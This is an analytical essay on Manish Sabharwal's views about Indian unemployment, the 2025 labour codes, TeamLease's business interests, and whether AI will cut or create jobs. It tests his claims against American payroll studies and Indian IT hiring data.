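He has also been careless about the unemployment rate. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the official 4.9 per cent was "not a fudge", but in the same interview called survey data "quite unreliable", although the rate comes from a survey. In *'India is getting better'* (Warrier, 2022), he said that unemployment had been 6 to 9 per cent since Independence and that India's labour problems were nothing new. That range fits an older measure based on days worked. On the usual yearly measure, unemployment rose from about 2 per cent in 2011–12 to about 6 per cent in 2017–18, before falling back. Nageswaran and Natarajan (2019) therefore had good reason to treat rising unemployment as a problem in *India's Quest for Jobs*. They looked to new and smaller firms for the answer, which is close to what Sabharwal and Agrawal had argued.

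Sabharwal thinks the diagnosis matters because a government that sees a shortage of jobs will "throw money from helicopters". He blames the rural employment guarantee, for example, for turning a high-growth, low-inflation economy into a low-growth, high-inflation one between 2004 and 2014. That is hard to believe, because the scheme began in 2006 and cost less than 1 per cent of national income. The economists Clément Imbert and John Papp found that it raised wages for private casual work, since employers had to compete with it. So a jobs programme can raise wages, at least for the poorest workers, before employers become more productive.

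### The labour codes and pay

The four labour codes, which took effect in November 2025, gave Sabharwal part of what he had asked for in 2018. Factories now need government permission for layoffs or closure only if they have at least 300 workers, up from 100. Employers must give every worker an appointment letter, and fixed-term staff can earn gratuity after one year. Ten central trade unions condemned the codes and held protests that month. They object in particular to the higher threshold and to tighter rules on strikes, which they say will weaken workers' bargaining power.

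In 2015 Sabharwal wrote that changing the benefit system would do more than changing the rules on hiring and firing. The labour codes make few of the benefit changes he wanted. EPFO and ESI contributions remain compulsory, and at least half of a worker's pay must now be counted when calculating them. If a worker earns Rs 20,000 a month and the employer had labelled only Rs 8,000 of it basic pay, the worker's provident fund deduction rises from Rs 960 to Rs 1,200. The worker saves more for retirement but takes home less, whereas Sabharwal wanted low-paid workers to be able to choose.

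Lighter regulation raises pay only if firms become more productive and share the gains. There is some evidence that it makes firms more productive. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992 and found that states that had amended labour law in favour of workers had lower output, employment and productivity in registered factories. Another economist, Aditya Bhattacharjea, has criticised how they classified the amendments.

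The second part is more doubtful. In India's registered factories, output per worker has grown much faster than workers' real pay since the early 1980s. A productive employer can afford higher wages, but may not pay them unless workers can bargain or leave for other jobs. The unions' objection is therefore serious, and Sabharwal's columns do not really answer it. The codes are only a year old, so it is too soon to see their effect on wages.

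Sabharwal offers the drug industry as proof that good policy and ambitious entrepreneurs can succeed together. Khanna and Sabharwal (2026) tell the story of Desh Bandhu Gupta, Sabharwal's father-in-law and the founder of the drug company Lupin, in *Made in India*. The industry is an odd example to use in support of deregulation, since it grew up under price controls and a 1970 law that denied patents on medicines themselves, which let Indian firms copy foreign drugs.

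### What TeamLease stands to gain

TeamLease gains when hiring becomes more formal, because it sells staffing to employers who follow the rules. The codes also let a staffing contractor work across India on a single licence, which suits TeamLease because it operates in 28 states.

TeamLease makes money from the regulatory complexity that Sabharwal wants to cut, through its staffing business and through TeamLease RegTech, formerly Avantis. Growth Is Good's *Manish Sabharwal On India's Regulatory Cholesterol* (2024) introduced him as the vice-chairman of that business. When he asks for fewer rules, he is partly arguing against his own company's interest.

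Sabharwal and Patil want employers and governments to exchange information digitally through "an ecosystem of regulatory tech providers", and TeamLease owns one of those providers. Business Today identified both writers as being with TeamLease but did not mention that the company sold this kind of software.

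## His view of AI and jobs, and the evidence on it

Sabharwal dismissed fears of automation before today's AI systems existed, for much the same reason that he dismisses talk of a jobs crisis. In Founding Fuel's *India doesn't have a jobs crisis, it has a wages crisis* in 2019, he said automation matters in a country with an income of $45,000 per person. He estimated India's at $1,500 and said the country first had to use its land, labour and capital better. He thought lighter regulation, better education and better infrastructure could raise income per person to $8,000 or $10,000 without any cutting-edge AI.

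This makes sense for a factory or a shop, because an owner buys a machine when it costs less than the workers it replaces, and Indian wages are low. It applies less to India's software exporters and call centres, whose customers are mostly in rich countries. An American bank compares the price of the software with what the Indian firm charges, and cheap enough software can undercut even Indian wages. The software industry employs only about one Indian worker in a hundred, but its jobs are the well-paid, formal kind that Sabharwal wants more of. *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), from the Isaac Centre for Public Policy at Ashoka University, similarly argues that AI threatens office work in a country that already has too few middle-skill jobs.

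In *Jobs Jumla*, a 2016 article in The Wire about automation, Sabharwal said that IT companies could grow faster with "far fewer numbers of people".

In February 2025 he spoke about regulating AI at a summit in Bengaluru. He objected to officials who ask businesses "Who allowed you to do this?", according to Pratap's *India's mentality of prohibition until permission is a tragedy*, and regretted that a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had challenged the American AI firms before an Indian one did. He wanted people from small towns to be free to trade some privacy for a job in the city, though a person who badly needs the job can hardly refuse. In an interview there, he called for thinking on AI that was "balanced rather than ideological" (Deccan Herald, *Our thinking on AI has to be balanced rather than ideological*, 2025).

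He also said at the summit that a big question was whether AI would be good at productivity or creativity. He expected huge consequences for labour markets and public finances if it was creative too. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so AI can probably be good at both.

### The March 2026 interview

Sabharwal set out his views most fully in *Let's Stop Treating AI Like COVID*, a Rediff interview with Warrier (2026). He compared forecasts about AI and jobs to palm reading and astrology. He said AI might lift low-skilled workers to the median, which he called a gift to humanity, or make the most skilled "uncatchable" and turn a 90–10 split into 99–1, but he did not say which he expected. He thought people who work with their hands had less to fear, and that AI might be "a productivity tool rather than an assassin" for office workers.

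His main objection to the forecasts is that they count gross job losses and leave out new jobs. If AI destroys 10 lakh jobs and employers create 12 lakh others, the gross loss is 10 lakh but the net gain is 2 lakh. A forecaster can identify which existing occupations a machine could do, but cannot list occupations that nobody has invented yet. He said that cars replaced horse buggies and created work in transport and logistics.

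India's software industry offers one example that supports his view. The Wire's 2016 article cited a forecast by HfS Research, an American firm, that automation would eliminate 640,000 low-skilled IT jobs in India in five years. The industry had about 3.7 million workers then and about 4.5 million five years later. Some of the low-skilled jobs may well have gone, but employers created more jobs overall than they cut.

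Sabharwal's two conclusions contradict each other. He said that nobody can predict the future, and then that the losses would be "more than compensated" by jobs elsewhere. That is a forecast of a net gain in jobs, and the difficulty of imagining new jobs doesn't make it any more reliable than a forecast of mass unemployment.

He supported it by saying that half of the jobs created in America in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s had not existed a decade earlier. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who compared successive official lists of job titles, found that about 8 per cent of American workers moved into new kinds of job in the 1980s and about 4 per cent in the 1990s. That was roughly 10 million people in the 1980s, when total employment grew by nearly 20 million, and 6 million in the 1990s, when it grew by about 18 million. Sabharwal's figure is about right for the 1980s and too high for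 the 1990s if "jobs created" means net growth in employment. It would be far too high as a share of all jobs. The calculation also compares gross additions with a net total, which is similar to the mixing of figures he criticises.

David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they also found that since about 1980 automation had reduced the demand for labour more strongly than before, while inventions that help workers had not raised it any faster.

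Sabharwal also distrusts the forecasters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. "Never ask a barber if you need a haircut," Sabharwal said, and he compared AI companies to arms makers, who profit whoever wins the war. When Warrier mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, Sabharwal answered that specialists have blind spots. Together, these objections would rule out almost everyone who knows the technology well. The objection about financial interest also applies to Sabharwal, since TeamLease earns its money from hiring.

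### Could Indian IT employment double?

Asked whether AI would engulf the whole labour market, Sabharwal predicted that Indian IT employment would grow from 5 million to 10 million, with people "doing different things", but he gave no date. He said India has only 4 or 5 per cent of the world technology market, and that AI would help it gain share because it has English speakers, engineers and long experience of fitting new software into companies' existing systems (systems integration). He said people had expected the German business software SAP to destroy Indian IT services, but Indian firms earned money installing it.

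He exaggerated two of these advantages. India has fewer English speakers than Europe. Its 2011 census counted about 129 million, and surveys suggest Europe has around twice as many. India also does not seem to train more engineers than China and America combined, since China alone awards well over a million engineering degrees a year. English may also matter less now that AI can write and translate it. The experience with integration is real and is the best part of his case, because large companies have old, badly documented systems that somebody has to connect to the new tools.

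But a bigger market share need not mean more workers if each worker produces more. Suppose the world market stays the same size and India doubles its share from 5 to 10 per cent. Employment doubles to 10 million if output per worker is unchanged. If AI also doubles output per worker, employment stays at 5 million, and India would need 20 per cent of the market to reach his figure of 10 million. The market could grow instead, but clients are asking for lower prices. Reuters' *TCS rejigs leadership team, creates new business units* (2026) described AI as a threat to the $315 billion industry because it leads to smaller teams and shorter projects, and clients want a share of the savings.

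### The case against him

Saurabh Mukherjea, founder of the investment firm Marcellus, expects three or four years of pain before India gains from AI. He told Warrier (2025), in *A Big Chunk Of India's Office Workers*, that large companies will replace office workers, and that many of these workers will become freelancers who clean data or train chatbots for foreign clients. He expects the number of gig workers in India to grow from 8 million to 30 or 40 million "very soon". That seems too fast, because he also put the number of office workers at 30 to 40 million, and more than half of them would have to switch unless the new gig workers came from elsewhere.

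Even a milder form of his prediction is a problem for Sabharwal. An office worker who becomes a freelancer still has work but loses the payslip and the employer's provident fund contribution. India could therefore be worse off by Sabharwal's own standard, which is wages, with no net loss of jobs.

Sanjeev Bikhchandani, co-founder of Info Edge, which owns the recruitment site Naukri.com, accepts that AI will create jobs but says they will not go to the people who lose their old ones. In Outlook Business' *Jobs in India Will Be in Jeopardy Due to AI*, he gave an example from February 2025. Info Edge had about 100 employees and 180 freelancers writing CVs for customers, and because of AI it stopped giving work to the freelancers, who would not appear in any count of layoffs.

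A year later he was more optimistic. Business Today (2026) reported him saying that bots could now phone thousands of small clients who paid too little to justify an employee's time. Using bots this way neither cuts nor creates jobs. Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL Technologies, told the same session not to believe that AI would create jobs.

### What payrolls show

The best-known evidence on who loses work to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It compares American occupations by how much of their work AI could do, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers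 had no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If employment in the less exposed occupations had risen from 100 to 110, it would have fallen to about 89 in the exposed ones. In *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, 冷眸 (2026) writes that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, that it shrinks once the researchers allow for education, and that part of it began before generative AI was widespread. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found the decline concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than assisting the worker. So AI can make workers more productive in some office jobs and still be what Sabharwal calls an "assassin" in others.

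*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) gives him more support. It used the official American household survey for June to August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The two studies can both be right, since a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop is not unemployed.

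Customer service is more relevant to India, because Indian call centres do the same kind of work. A review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses the ADP payrolls to show that employment of young American customer service representatives fell after the launch of ChatGPT, while employment of older ones held fairly steady or grew. Because these jobs are in America, the figures do not show what happened to the work that American companies send to India.

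In India itself, the five largest IT firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, was then laying off nearly 20,000 people. Company figures, including those in Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, and IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026), give this breakdown:

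| | Net change in staff, April–September 2026 | New graduates who joined |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | +13,537 | about 24,000 |
| Infosys | about +4,500 | 8,000 |
| HCLTech | +3,158 | 7,192 |
| Wipro and Tech Mahindra | about −5,000 | 1,000 at Wipro |

Total staff at the firms still rose by 16,000, and TCS says it does not expect AI to reduce its workforce. But the firms took on at least 40,000 graduates, so departures exceeded experienced hires by at least 24,000. Mid-career workers in India are also affected, whereas the gap in America is among the young. Neeti Sharma, who runs TeamLease's IT staffing business, told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring among people with five to 12 years' experience, in work such as manual testing and application maintenance. She said hiring for AI, cloud and security roles was growing by about 16 per cent a year, but IT hiring as a whole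 had fallen by 3 per cent.

Graduate hiring is also well below its peak. TCS planned to hire 25,000 graduates this year and Infosys 20,000, down from about 100,000 and 85,000 in 2021–22. AI cannot explain all of the drop, because 2021–22 was a boom and demand had weakened before AI could do much of the work. But in Hindustan Times' *'We are not creating new jobs'* (2026), Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, blamed AI and the cost of data centres for slower hiring.

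### Past technologies and AI agents

Sabharwal's examples are technologies that did one kind of work and left the rest to people. SAP's software could keep a company's accounts, but people had to install it, and Indian engineers did that work. By late 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out a whole task instead of answering one question, often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, including some of the integration work he is relying on. If agents can also learn the new tasks that AI creates, the old pattern may not repeat.

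AI agents have also moved into Indian offices. *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't* (Aiyar, 2026) gives the example of Bajaj Finance, where bots call customers and close loans. Companies still adopt such systems more slowly than the technology improves, and they need someone to answer for mistakes. Shantanu Rooj, who runs TeamLease's education technology business, told PTI in September 2026 that cost and regulation would decide the pace. He also said AI was "not a passing shower" but more like climate change, a much less calm view than Sabharwal's.

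Sabharwal advises preparing for the future instead of predicting it, through better education, more apprenticeships and the lighter regulation he already wanted. These measures would be useful in many possible futures, which is a good argument for them. But deciding what apprentices should learn requires some prediction. His list also includes nothing for people who lose a job and cannot find another, although he had himself brought up the cost to public finances a year earlier.

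### Figures that would decide the matter for India

Total IT employment is the most direct test of his prediction. To reach 10 million in ten years, the industry must add about half a million people a year, or 7 per cent. The five largest firms, with around 1.5 million staff, are growing at about 2 per cent a year, a rate at which employment would take 35 years to double. The count should include multinationals' own offices in India, since some of the work may be moving there. If revenue kept rising for several years while employment fell, his prediction would look wrong.

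LinkedIn's India head said the country had added 311,000 AI-related jobs since 2023 (Business Today, *India added 311,000 AI related jobs since 2023*, 2026). This is a gross figure that doesn't subtract jobs lost, and some of the jobs may be old ones with new titles.

India could attempt a rough version of the American comparison for young workers. The EPFO already publishes monthly counts of new provident fund members by age and industry, which Sabharwal's 2017 task force helped bring about. If the number of new members aged 22 to 25 fell in software and business services but not elsewhere, that would be a warning, though the data show workers' industries and not their occupations.

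Pay and job security are harder to follow. Existing surveys do not systematically track whether the new AI roles are stable jobs or piecework, according to a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras described by Deshmukh (2026) in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*. A rise in total employment could therefore hide an increase in what Sabharwal calls employed poverty.
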